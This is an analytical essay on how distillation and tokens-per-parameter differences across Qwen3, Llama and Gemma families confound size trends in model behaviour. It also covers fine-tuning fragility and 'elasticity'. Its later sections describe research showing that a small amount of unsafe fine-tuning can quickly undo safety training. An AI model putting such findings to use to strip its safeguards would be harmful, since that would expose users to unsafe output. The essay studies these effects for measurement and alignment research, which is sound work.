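Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models without a teacher, except that the shared corpus included text generated by Qwen2.5. After pretraining, it distilled the five smallest dense models (0.6B to 14B) and the 30B mixture-of-experts model from the 32B model and the 235B flagship.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes two phases of distillation. In the off-policy phase, the student trains on answers that the teachers wrote, some preceded by a long chain of reasoning and some not. This gives it basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch between the two styles. In the on-policy phase, the student writes its own answer to each prompt, and training moves its probabilities at every position of that answer toward the teacher's.

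The on-policy phase exists because a student that learns only from a teacher's text is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. If a small model makes an error in the third line of a calculation, it has to continue from a line that its teacher would probably never have written. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, describes the method as a way to cover the situations that the student's own output creates. Zhang notes that the teacher then has to score text containing errors and odd reasoning, where its probabilities may be less reliable.

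On-policy distillation often uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. This version mostly penalizes the student for saying things the teacher wouldn't. In the milk example it is 0.33, with "shoe" alone contributing +0.54 and the other words contributing small negative amounts. The forward divergence is 0.20 in the same example, and its positive contributions come from the three sensible words that the student underrates, so it mostly penalizes the student for neglecting things the teacher would say. Alibaba's description of this step refers only to "the KL divergence", without specifying the direction.

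Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Both runs started from the same 8B model, which had already gone through off-policy distillation, and used only math and coding prompts.

| Further training of Qwen3 8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
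| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on both tests with a tenth of the computing time. Alibaba also reports that only distillation raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 competition and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 one. It takes this as a sign that the teacher expanded what the student could do. But each competition has 30 problems, so the gain is one problem per year, which is much less convincing than the main scores.

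Alibaba post-trained its largest models, the 32B and 235B, in four stages: brief training on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, training to combine the two answer styles, and reinforcement learning with rewards for more than 20 kinds of task. It skipped these stages for each smaller model by using distillation. The post-training of the two larger models therefore relied largely on rewards, while the smaller models learned largely from those two.

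The Qwen3 teacher models were themselves trained briefly on another model's output. To introduce them to reasoning, Alibaba had QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, write several solutions to each problem, then filtered out the bad ones and trained on a small selection of the rest. The 235B model therefore began post-training on text from a model with about a seventh of its parameters.

In Llama 3.1, the smaller models receive only text from the larger ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the most detail about code. The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when Meta trained them on examples written by a larger model, but training the 405B on its own examples didn't help and sometimes made it worse. To get useful data for the 405B, Meta had Llama 3 models write about a million coding dialogues and tested the solutions automatically. When a solution failed, Meta gave the model the error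 and had it try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after correction, and Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check. The same example can therefore count as distillation for the 8B model and self-training for the 405B.

Meta's account covers only Llama 3.1. The original Llama 3 8B and 70B came out three months before the flagship, so they may have had less help from it or none. Researchers who write "Llama 3 8B" should say whether they used the original or the 3.1 version.

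Google fine-tuned Gemma 2 mostly on answers from "the teacher, that is a larger model", and then also distilled on-policy. It then used reinforcement learning with a reward model (a model that scores answers) about ten times the size of the model in training. The report describes one recipe for the whole family. If that recipe applied to the 27B, the largest Gemma 2 model, it also learned from a larger model outside the family during post-training. The Gemma 3 recipe is similar and uses "a large IT teacher", meaning an instruction-tuned one.

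Developers no longer use teachers only to make small models. Zhang cites technical reports on Qwen3 and, from 2026, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as evidence that on-policy distillation is now a standard tool in post-training. Together these reports describe using it to transfer skill from strong models to weak ones, to merge several specialist models into one, and to keep a model from losing earlier skills in later stages of training. In the last two cases the teacher can be the same size as the student, so even the largest model in a family may have had a teacher.

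### Larger teachers don't always make better students

It would be convenient if a stronger teacher always made a better student, because then researchers could rank the members of a family by how much help they got. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested this at Princeton. They pretrained 24 teachers, in four sizes and with six token counts each, and used every one of them to teach a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens. The student's loss was a mixture:

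L = (1 − α) · L_text + α · L_teacher

L_text is the ordinary loss on the actual next token, and L_teacher is the KL divergence from the teacher. At α = 0 there is no teacher, and at α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher, as in the formula Google gives for Gemma 2. Lu and Liu tried six values of α for each teacher and kept the best. The table shows how much the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks improved over the same model trained without a teacher. Each column is a teacher size.

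| Teacher's pretraining tokens | 0.7B | 1.7B | 3.8B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300 billion | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

Among briefly trained teachers, the largest was the best. Among the teachers trained longest, the one the same size as the student was the best, and the 8B model was a worse teacher after training on 300 billion tokens than after 30 billion. Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher's usefulness depends on how well it fits the student. Weak teachers also helped. A 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%, even though it was worse than the student on every measure.

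These differences are small. The student's accuracy without a teacher was about 40%, so a 4.3% improvement is less than two percentage points, and the gap between the 1.7B and 8B teachers at 300 billion tokens is roughly 0.6 points. The results also depend on the measure. On unseen text from the training corpus, the student of the 8B teacher improved by 4.0% and that of the 1.7B teacher by 3.3%. The experiment is fairly clear evidence that the benefit of a stronger teacher levels off, but weaker evidence that it reverses.

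In its Gemma 3 report, Google suspects that earlier studies favored small teachers because a worse teacher can keep the student from fitting its training data too closely (a regularizing effect), and that this mattered more in those studies than the better information from a strong teacher. The Princeton result may therefore not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, which trained on 765 tokens per parameter, compared with about 29 for the Princeton student.

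Results from post-training suggest that larger teachers tend to be better. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students of several sizes on reasoning written by either Gemma 2 9B or Gemma 2 27B. On four of five reasoning tasks, students of the 27B teacher did as well as or better than students of the 9B teacher at every size. On the fifth, which involves working out when events happened, the smaller students did better with the 9B teacher.

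The benefit also varies with the size of the student. When Lu and Liu gave every student the same 8B teacher and trained teacher and students on 50 billion tokens each, benchmark accuracy improved by 1.9% for a 0.7B student, 3.2% for 1.7B, 3.0% for 3.8B and 3.1% for 8B. The 0.7B student did better with a 3.8B teacher. We therefore can't assume that a shared teacher helps every member of a family equally, or that it helps the smallest most.

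### Which models are students

The next table summarizes what the developers disclose. "No teacher" in the pretraining column means ordinary next-token prediction.

| Models | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | No teacher | Text written by a larger model |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No teacher | Its own text, with code tested automatically |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | Cut from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained on probabilities from the 8B and 70B | Similar recipe to Llama 3.1 |
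| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Probabilities from a larger model | Text from a larger model, plus on-policy distillation |
| Gemma 2 27B | No teacher | Apparently the same as the 2B and 9B |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Probabilities from a teacher, for 256 sampled tokens | Distillation from a large instruction-tuned model |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B, and 30B | No teacher | Off-policy, then on-policy distillation from the 32B or 235B |
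| Qwen3 32B, 235B | No teacher | Some text from QwQ-32B, then mostly reinforcement learning |
| MiMo, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 | Outside Zhang's survey | On-policy distillation, for various purposes |

The break between students and other models in a family can fall in different places in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. In Gemma 2, it lies between the 9B and the 27B among the pretrained models, but there may be no break among the instruction-tuned ones. None of Qwen3's pretrained models had a teacher, but its instruction-tuned models have a break between 14B and 32B. The 30B mixture-of-experts model complicates this, because it is a student with almost as many total parameters as one of its possible teachers. When Llama's 1B and 3B models are compared with the 8B, the break falls between the 3B and the 8B in both versions, because the two smaller models are cut-down copies of the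 8B.

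## What the slope of a size trend measures when training varies too

When tokens per parameter and distillation change along with model size, the slope of a size trend combines the effects of all three, though researchers read it as the effect of size. A little algebra shows how much each effect contributes to the slope and when a researcher can separate them.

Write N for a model's parameters, D for its pretraining tokens and R for its tokens per parameter, so that R = D/N. Let K be 1 for a distilled member of a family and 0 for a member that had no teacher. Taking logarithms of R = D/N gives

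log R = log D − log N

If N changes, D or R has to change too, so a researcher who wants to vary "only size" has to choose whether to hold D or R constant.

### Three meanings of "only size varies"

A researcher training a 405B model to compare with Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, could hold constant the total tokens, the tokens per parameter or the loss. The table shows how much training the 405B model would need in each case.

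| Held constant | Tokens for the 405B model | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 15 trillion | 37 |
| Tokens per parameter | 759 trillion | 1,875 |
| Loss | about 0.5 trillion | 1.3 |

The last row comes from the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. The formula predicts that the 8B model's loss is 0.26 above the lowest possible, and that a 405B model would reach the same loss after about 540 billion tokens. This applies the formula far outside its fitted range, so the figure is rough.

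The right comparison depends on what the researcher wants to know. Comparing models at equal tokens suits a developer with a fixed corpus deciding whether to train a bigger model on it. Comparing at equal tokens per parameter suits a forecaster who expects developers to scale parameters and data together, as the compute-optimal rule recommends. Comparing at equal loss suits someone who suspects that bigger models behave differently only because they predict text better, and wants to test whether parameter count has any other effect.

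For ordinary abilities, size and token count seem to matter very little among models with the same loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pretrained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, plus 28 smaller ones, all on the same corpus. On 12 tests, models with equal loss scored about the same, whatever their size and token count. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on a trivia test and −0.80 on MMLU, where every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. The one exception was among Meta's original LLaMA models, where the 65B version did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published curves caused this. They did not test safety behaviors, which may not follow loss so closely.

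If a behavior depends only on loss, model size has no effect on it at equal loss. Size does have an effect at equal tokens, because a bigger model reaches a lower loss on the same text. The effect is larger still at equal tokens per parameter, because the bigger model also trains on more text. Three researchers could therefore report three different size effects for this behavior and all be correct.

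Some papers keep these questions separate. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) trained models of four sizes on 164 million tokens each and found that its modified model's extra loss over an ordinary model grew with size from 1.18 to 2.15. Because 164 million tokens is far below the compute-optimal amount at every size, the paper leaves open whether the extra loss would shrink with enough data. More often, researchers assume that training doesn't vary. *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation* (2025) compares Qwen2.5 14B and 32B on the grounds that training is "presumably kept the same" within a family. If Alibaba trained both on 18 trillion tokens, the totals match, but the 14B model got 1,286 tokens per parameter and the 32B model got 563.

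### Which families hold what constant

Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 hold total training tokens constant, or nearly so, across sizes. None of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 holds tokens per parameter constant across all its sizes, but the older Cerebras-GPT family does. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cerebras trained each of these models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter.

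Such families are rare because they take so much compute to train. Pretraining compute, 6ND, equals 6RN², so at a constant ratio it grows with the square of the size. Training Meta's 405B model at the 8B model's ratio would take 49 times the compute Meta actually used for it. Training the 8B model at the 405B model's ratio needs only about 310 billion tokens, but it makes the small model worse. Compute is also a limit at much smaller sizes. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) trained its ten smallest architectures, up to 110 million parameters, at 10, 20, 80 and 320 tokens per parameter. It stopped at 20 for the six larger ones because completing the set would have taken ten times as much compute as the whole experiment.

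Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models come close by accident, since they have similar ratios of training tokens to parameters and both had a teacher. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) uses this pair, along with the smallest and largest models it tested from five other families, to study how storing a model's weights at very low precision damages its ability to define rare words. The larger model usually loses less of this ability. The paper warns that the released files don't show how much training data and compute went into each size. But Google's report gives the token counts, which make the Gemma 2 comparison cleaner than the paper could assume.

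### Why one family can't separate size from tokens per parameter

If D is the same for every member, log R equals a constant minus log N, so a plot of any behavior against log R is the mirror image of the plot against log N. Suppose a score rises 4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Three explanations fit every data point equally well.

| Effect of 10× parameters, at equal tokens per parameter | Effect of 10× tokens per parameter, at equal size | Trend in a constant-token family |
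|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0 | +4 |
| 0 | −4 | +4 |
| +10 | +6 | +4 |

The data determine only the difference between the two effects. Testing more prompts, or adding more model sizes trained on the same number of tokens, measures that difference more precisely but doesn't show how large each effect is.

Demographers have faced the same problem for decades. A person's age equals the year of the survey (the period) minus the year of birth (the cohort), so in a survey taken in a single year, older respondents were also born earlier. If the oldest respondents have smaller vocabularies, the cause might be aging, or it might be that fewer of them went to college. Fosse and Winship (2019) show in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that such a survey estimates the age effect minus the cohort effect. The correspondence with model comparisons is exact, with log D as the survey year, log N as the birth year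 and log R as age, so a constant-token family corresponds to a survey taken in one year.

Demographers can repeat the survey in other years, and AI researchers can find models of the same size with different token counts, but this solves only part of the problem. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, imagines a world in which health rises by 1 with each year of age, each calendar year and each later year of birth. Because age is period minus cohort, this world produces exactly the same data as one in which health rises by 2 with each calendar year and the other two have no effect. Likewise, no dataset can be used to estimate separate linear effects for all three of log N, log D and log R. This matters less for language models, because the developer's choice of N and D determines R, so two effects are enough to describe the developer's options.

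Both reviews explain that when survey year, age and birth year all vary, demographers can estimate any bends in the three effects, even though the straight-line parts stay ambiguous. They can't do this with a single survey year. The same problem arises in a constant-token family, where R is an exact function of N, so a bend in the effect of one can't be distinguished from a bend in the effect of the other. If every model in the family trained on the same number of tokens, the bend that Deniz and colleagues interpreted as a minimum size could equally be a response to tokens per parameter.

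A constant ratio causes the opposite problem. D then rises in step with N, so the researcher gets a clean size effect at equal tokens per parameter but can't tell how much of it comes from the extra parameters and how much from the extra text. Kricheli and colleagues analyze this for the loss formula. If every run uses k tokens per parameter, and the exponents α and β are equal, the formula shrinks to

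L = E + (A + B·k^−α)/N^α

The runs determine the sum in parentheses but not A or B individually. In the 2022 fit the exponents are 0.34 and 0.28, close enough that A and B are still hard to separate. On Kricheli and colleagues' grid of small models, the confidence interval for A was on the order of 10,000 times as wide as the one for the sum. They conclude that researchers can't use runs at one ratio to tell how much of an improvement came from size and how much from data.

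### What the fitted slope adds up to

Suppose a behavior score y depends on size, tokens per parameter and distillation:

y = a + b_N·log N + b_R·log R + b_K·K + noise

Here b_N is the effect of size at equal tokens per parameter and equal distillation. A researcher who records only size fits a line to y against log N. The least-squares slope of that line is the covariance of y with log N, divided by the variance of log N. Substituting the equation for y splits the covariance into a piece for each term. The constant contributes nothing, and the noise contributes nothing on average if it is unrelated to size. Dividing the remaining pieces by the variance of log N leaves

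fitted slope = b_N + b_R·m_R + b_K·m_K

where m_R is the slope of log R on log N across the family, and m_K is the slope of K on log N. Each omitted variable adds its own effect on the behavior, multiplied by how steeply it changes with size. It does no harm if either number is zero. Statisticians know this as Cochran's formula and econometricians as the omitted-variable bias formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022). The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it in the same product form.

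A researcher who cares about equal tokens can rewrite the formula by replacing log R with log D − log N:

fitted slope = (b_N − b_R) + b_R·m_D + b_K·m_K

The term b_N − b_R is the effect of size at equal tokens, and m_D, the slope of log D on log N, is always m_R + 1. The fitted slope is the same in both versions, but they differ in how much of it counts as bias.

Published sizes and token counts are enough to calculate the multipliers for the pretrained models. K's slope is per natural-log unit of size.

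| Family | m_D | m_R | m_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.41 |

For Llama 3.1, the fitted slope is almost exactly the effect of size at equal tokens, but it differs from the effect at equal tokens per parameter by nearly all of b_R. For Gemma 2, the slope is closer to the effect at equal tokens per parameter, differing from it by a fifth of b_R. But it also includes −0.41 times the effect of distillation, whichever of the two size effects it is used to estimate.

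### A clear trend with no size effect

Suppose model size does not affect a behavior once tokens per parameter are equal, so b_N = 0. The behavior's rate is 10% plus 5 points for every factor of ten in tokens per parameter. A developer trains three models on the same 10 trillion tokens. The last column shows the result if the developer had instead used 1,000 tokens per parameter for all three.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Rate at 10 trillion tokens | Rate at 1,000 tokens per parameter |
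|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10,000 | 30% | 25% |
| 10B | 1,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 100B | 100 | 20% | 25% |

A researcher who tests the three released models finds that their rates fall exactly on a line that drops 5 points per tenfold increase in size, as the formula predicts with b_R = 5 and m_R = −1. The exact fit does not show what causes the drop. Extending the line to a model with 1 trillion parameters predicts a rate of 15%, which is correct if the developer trains the new model on the same 10 trillion tokens. If the developer instead keeps the 100B model's ratio and uses 100 trillion tokens, the true rate is 20%, the same as the 100B model's.

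Holding loss constant between 8B and 405B, as in the first table, cuts tokens per parameter from 1,875 to 1.3. For this behavior, the size effect at equal loss would be −9.2 points per tenfold increase in model size, compared with −5 at equal tokens and 0 at equal tokens per parameter.

### Distillation makes a step

Gemma 2's m_K of −0.41 can be checked by hand. The natural logarithms of 2.6, 9.2 and 27.2 (billion parameters) are 0.96, 2.22 and 3.30, with a mean of 2.16. The deviations from the mean are −1.20, 0.06 and 1.14, and their squares add up to 2.76. K is 1 for the two smaller models and 0 for the largest, so the slope's numerator is −1.20 + 0.06 = −1.14. Dividing by 2.76 gives −0.41 per natural-log unit, or about −0.95 per tenfold increase in size. If having a teacher raises a score by 10 points and nothing else affects it, the fitted trend falls by about 9.5 points per tenfold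 increase in size.

The shape of the trend is a better clue than its slope to whether size or distillation explains it. Suppose the two students both score 30 and the 27B model scores 20. A steady effect of size would put 5.4 points of that 10-point drop between the 2B and the 9B, because the 9B lies a little over halfway between the other two on a logarithmic axis. Distillation alone would put the whole drop between the 9B and the 27B. Comparing the two students therefore tests whether the trend is a line or a step, without requiring a model from another family.

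The test needs fairly precise measurements. If the score is a rate estimated from 300 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference between the students is about 3.5 points, too large to distinguish a gap of 5.4 points from zero with any confidence. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 1.9 points. The step may also be less clean, since Lu and Liu found that students of different sizes gained different amounts from the same teacher. Qwen3's instruction-tuned models are better suited to the test because five ordinary students are smaller than the 32B, so a step would follow a long flat stretch.

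A step in Gemma 2's scores also has a competing explanation. Tokens per parameter are nearly the same for the 2B and 9B models and drop for the largest, so log R and K have a correlation of 0.98 across the three models. Each of the three sets of effects below reproduces the scores of 30, 30 and 20 exactly.

| Effect of 10× parameters | Effect of 10× tokens per parameter | Effect of distillation |
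|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +10 |
| −3.2 | +32.8 | 0 |
| −1.6 | +16.4 | +5 |

Any weighted average of the first two rows also fits. The full equation has four unknowns (the constant and three effects), and three models give only three equations, so there are infinitely many solutions. Dropping one effect makes the fit exact but leaves no data to check it. The ratio of tokens to parameters falls by less than half between the 9B and the 27B, so it would need an enormous effect to produce the step. Distillation is the more plausible cause, but that conclusion relies on judgment from outside the data.

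### What family effects remove from a pooled regression

Researchers often respond to small families by pooling many of them in one regression and giving each its own constant, known as a family fixed effect:

y = a_f + b·log N + noise

The constant a_f accounts for anything that is the same for every member of family f, such as the tokenizer or the developer's approach to safety. Fitting this equation is the same as subtracting each family's average from its members' scores and sizes, then fitting one line to what remains. If one developer trains every model on 2 trillion tokens and another uses 15 trillion, the subtraction removes that difference.

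Subtracting family averages doesn't remove anything that changes with size inside a family. When total tokens are constant within a family, a member whose log N is 1 above the family average has a log R 1 below it, and the subtraction leaves both differences unchanged. With a hundred such families, b would still estimate b_N − b_R, only with a narrower confidence interval. Plümper and Troeger make the general point that fixed-effects estimates are biased when an omitted factor varies within units and correlates with an included variable.

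The pooled slope is an average of the family slopes, weighted by each family's sum of squared deviations in log N, so families with a wide range of sizes count more. Suppose a harmful behavior rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in size, distillation adds 10 points, and tokens per parameter have no effect. A family with Llama 3.1's sizes and no distilled models has a slope of +5. A family like Gemma 2 has a slope of 5 − 9.5, or −4.5, so the trend reverses even though size has the same effect in both families. Pooling the two with family effects gives a slope of +2.5, half the true value. Distillation could therefore produce the kind of reversal that Bowen and colleagues found in Gemma 2, as they suggest.

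Some researchers also let the slope differ by family, as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* does. This shows how the slopes differ between families, but each family's slope still contains its own m_R and m_K.

A size trend can reflect training differences even when families have no constant differences. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) modeled how often language models violated safety rules, using their size, their release date and an intercept for each family, and estimated the variance of the intercepts as zero. The paper concludes that size and recency explain most of the differences between families, and that safety improves with scale much as capabilities do. The zero variance suggests that the families have no constant differences left to explain, but it is equally compatible with a size slope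 that comes entirely from training differences within each family.

If total tokens vary between families but not within them, only a comparison between families can include models of similar size with different training, and family effects discard that comparison. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses it. The study tested whether 41 open models could track a character's mistaken belief, and regressed accuracy on log parameters, log tokens and whether the model had instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by about 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the token count had no statistically significant effect. Because tokens are in the regression, the 8 points estimate the effect of size at equal tokens. But models from different families also differ in their training text and tokenizers, which family effects would account for.

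## How overtraining changes the effect of later fine-tuning

In the formula for the fitted slope, b_R is the effect of tokens per parameter on the measured behavior. There is now some evidence about its sign for behaviors that come from fine-tuning. Most deliberate safety training is fine-tuning, and so are most attempts to undo it. A small model that trained on thousands of tokens per parameter might respond to either one differently from its flagship, even with the same fine-tuning data and settings. Researchers can test this without comparing sizes by taking checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining and fine-tuning each in the same way.

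### Instruction tuning after longer pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* using checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during pretraining. They used three public models and also pretrained some very small ones.

| Model | Fewest pretraining tokens | Most pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter at most |
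|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04T | 3.1T | 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08T | 3.9T | 560 |
| Amber 7B | 0.12T | 1.3T | 190 |
| Their own, 15M | 4B | 128B | 8,500 |
| Their own, 30M | 4B | 128B | 4,300 |
| Their own, 90M | 4B | 128B | 1,400 |

The main result is for OLMo-1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned each of its checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 180,000 instructions paired with the answers people preferred. They tried several learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters, and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval. In that test, a judge model compares the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a reference model.

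Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token model was no better than the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion, so the last 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining brought no benefit after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a different instruction dataset, TULU, also gave worse results past about 2.5 trillion tokens. When the model was fine-tuned to handle images, its image scores kept rising with more pretraining, but some of its text scores fell.

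Springer and colleagues call this drop "catastrophic overtraining". The term covers only overtraining that does harm. OLMo-2-7B, for example, showed no drop up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

The study tested instruction following and general ability but not safety behavior, even though Anthropic-HH was built to make assistants harmless as well as helpful. The study is relevant here because safety training is also a small update to a model that has already learned from an enormous corpus.

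### Fragile weights

Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as token count, because developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their small models in separate runs and lowered the learning rate to zero in each. They then added random noise to the models' weights, using the same amount at every token count.

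The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had pretrained for longer. Since the models without noise also improved with more pretraining, perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose. With more noise, it began rising earlier. Fine-tuning the 30-million-parameter models at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The distance fine-tuning moved the weights depended on the learning rate and hardly at all on the amount of pretraining, so the extra damage came from the weights being easier to disrupt.

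A lower learning rate does less damage, but the model may learn the new task less well. Even with the learning rate tuned for the new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text after four of the six fine-tuning tasks the paper plots. It also worsened performance on the new task in two of the six.

Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network, a model simple enough to analyze exactly. It learns a set of features of different strengths, strongest first, so longer pretraining means more and weaker features. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives noise one more thing to damage. If the weights then receive noise with variance γ², and d is the width of the network, the change in loss from having learned the feature is

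(2dγ² − σ)·σ

Features stronger than 2dγ² are worth learning and weaker ones are not. Suppose the features have strengths 10, 5, 2 and 1, and 2dγ² is 3. Leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on what the network has learned, the losses are:

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 52 |
| 4 | 0 | 54 |

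Without noise, more pretraining always helps. With noise, the best place to stop is after two features.

Fine-tuning works similarly in this network. It changes the strength of features the network has already learned, but a feature still at zero strength stays there. If the new task requires a feature at more than twice its pretrained strength, the overshoot hurts performance on the original task more than never having learned the feature would. Penalizing large changes to the weights delays the turning point, but the network then fits the new task less well.

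### Token count or learning rate

Overtraining's effect on later fine-tuning may come from the learning rate schedule as much as from the number of tokens. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. They estimated each checkpoint's sharpness, meaning how much its predictions change when its weights move slightly. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it was lowered. The amount of general ability that SmolLM3 lost after fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

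Rofin and colleagues conclude that the lower learning rate drives the effect, "rather than token budget alone", though they say their evidence is correlational. If they are right, two models in the same family with the same learning-rate schedule may be similarly fragile whatever their token counts. However, the small models in the earlier study all finished with a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with more tokens. But a longer run also takes more steps at low learning rates, so that experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

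In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints while shifting gradually from the pretraining objective to instruction tuning. This reduced the harm from longer pretraining, as did mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Two studies that give the same safety data to the same overtrained model could therefore get different results if they fine-tune it differently.

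### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a little fine-tuning can undo a lot of safety training. It defines a model as elastic if a simple procedure can return it almost to its earlier behavior using far less data than it took to change that behavior. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior. Rebound is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to that original behavior faster the more fine-tuning has changed its behavior.

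Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and then trains on a still smaller third one. Under the theory's assumptions, its fit to each of the first two worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker one more:

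F ∝ |D_i| · Δ_i

Here |D_i| is the size of dataset i, which acts as the stiffness of the spring, and Δ_i is how far the model drifts from that data. If pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and safety training used 15 billion, the model drifts on the order of 1,000 times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data. The proof assumes that the model learned all the data as one mixture, so the result does not depend on the order of training.

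To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B and saved three checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on text written by later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on text written by earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B trained on safe answers, the loss across the longest gap between checkpoints was 0.228 backward and 0.271 forward. However, the two directions use different text, and the backward loss may be lower simply because earlier checkpoints write text that is easier to predict.

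The rebound test is closer to an attack on safety training. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the safety of the responses after each amount of unsafe data. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline later slowed, which the researchers attribute to resistance as each model nears its pretrained behavior again.

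They ran the same test on models that differed in size and on checkpoints that differed in pretraining data:

| What varied | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Qwen 0.5B, 4B and 7B | Larger models fell faster at first, then more slowly |
| Pretraining tokens | TinyLlama at 2T, 2.5T and 3T | Longer-trained checkpoints fell faster at first, then more slowly |

Another TinyLlama experiment, with 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, gave the same trend. Only the token comparison is controlled, because TinyLlama's checkpoints are the same size and come from the same run. The three Qwen models come from a released family, and Ji and colleagues don't say how many tokens each trained on. If Alibaba used the same corpus for all three, the 0.5B model had 14 times as many tokens per parameter as the 7B. That should have made it rebound more, yet it rebounded least, so the effect of size at equal tokens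 per parameter would be even larger than the experiment suggests. Ji and colleagues leave measuring how much elasticity grows with parameter count to future work.

### Which way the size trend bends

In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, the smallest models were trained on the most tokens per parameter. How this distorts a safety trend across model sizes depends on which part of fine-tuning it affects.

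| Possible effect of more tokens per parameter | What happens to the smallest members | How larger members look as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training takes hold less well | They misbehave more after the same safety training | Safer than their size alone would make them |
| Later fine-tuning undoes safety training more easily | They lose more of their safety | More robust than their size alone would make them |
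| Harmful fine-tuning takes hold less well | They learn less of the harmful behavior | More vulnerable than their size alone would make them |

In families like these, any of the three effects could produce a size trend even if size itself did nothing.

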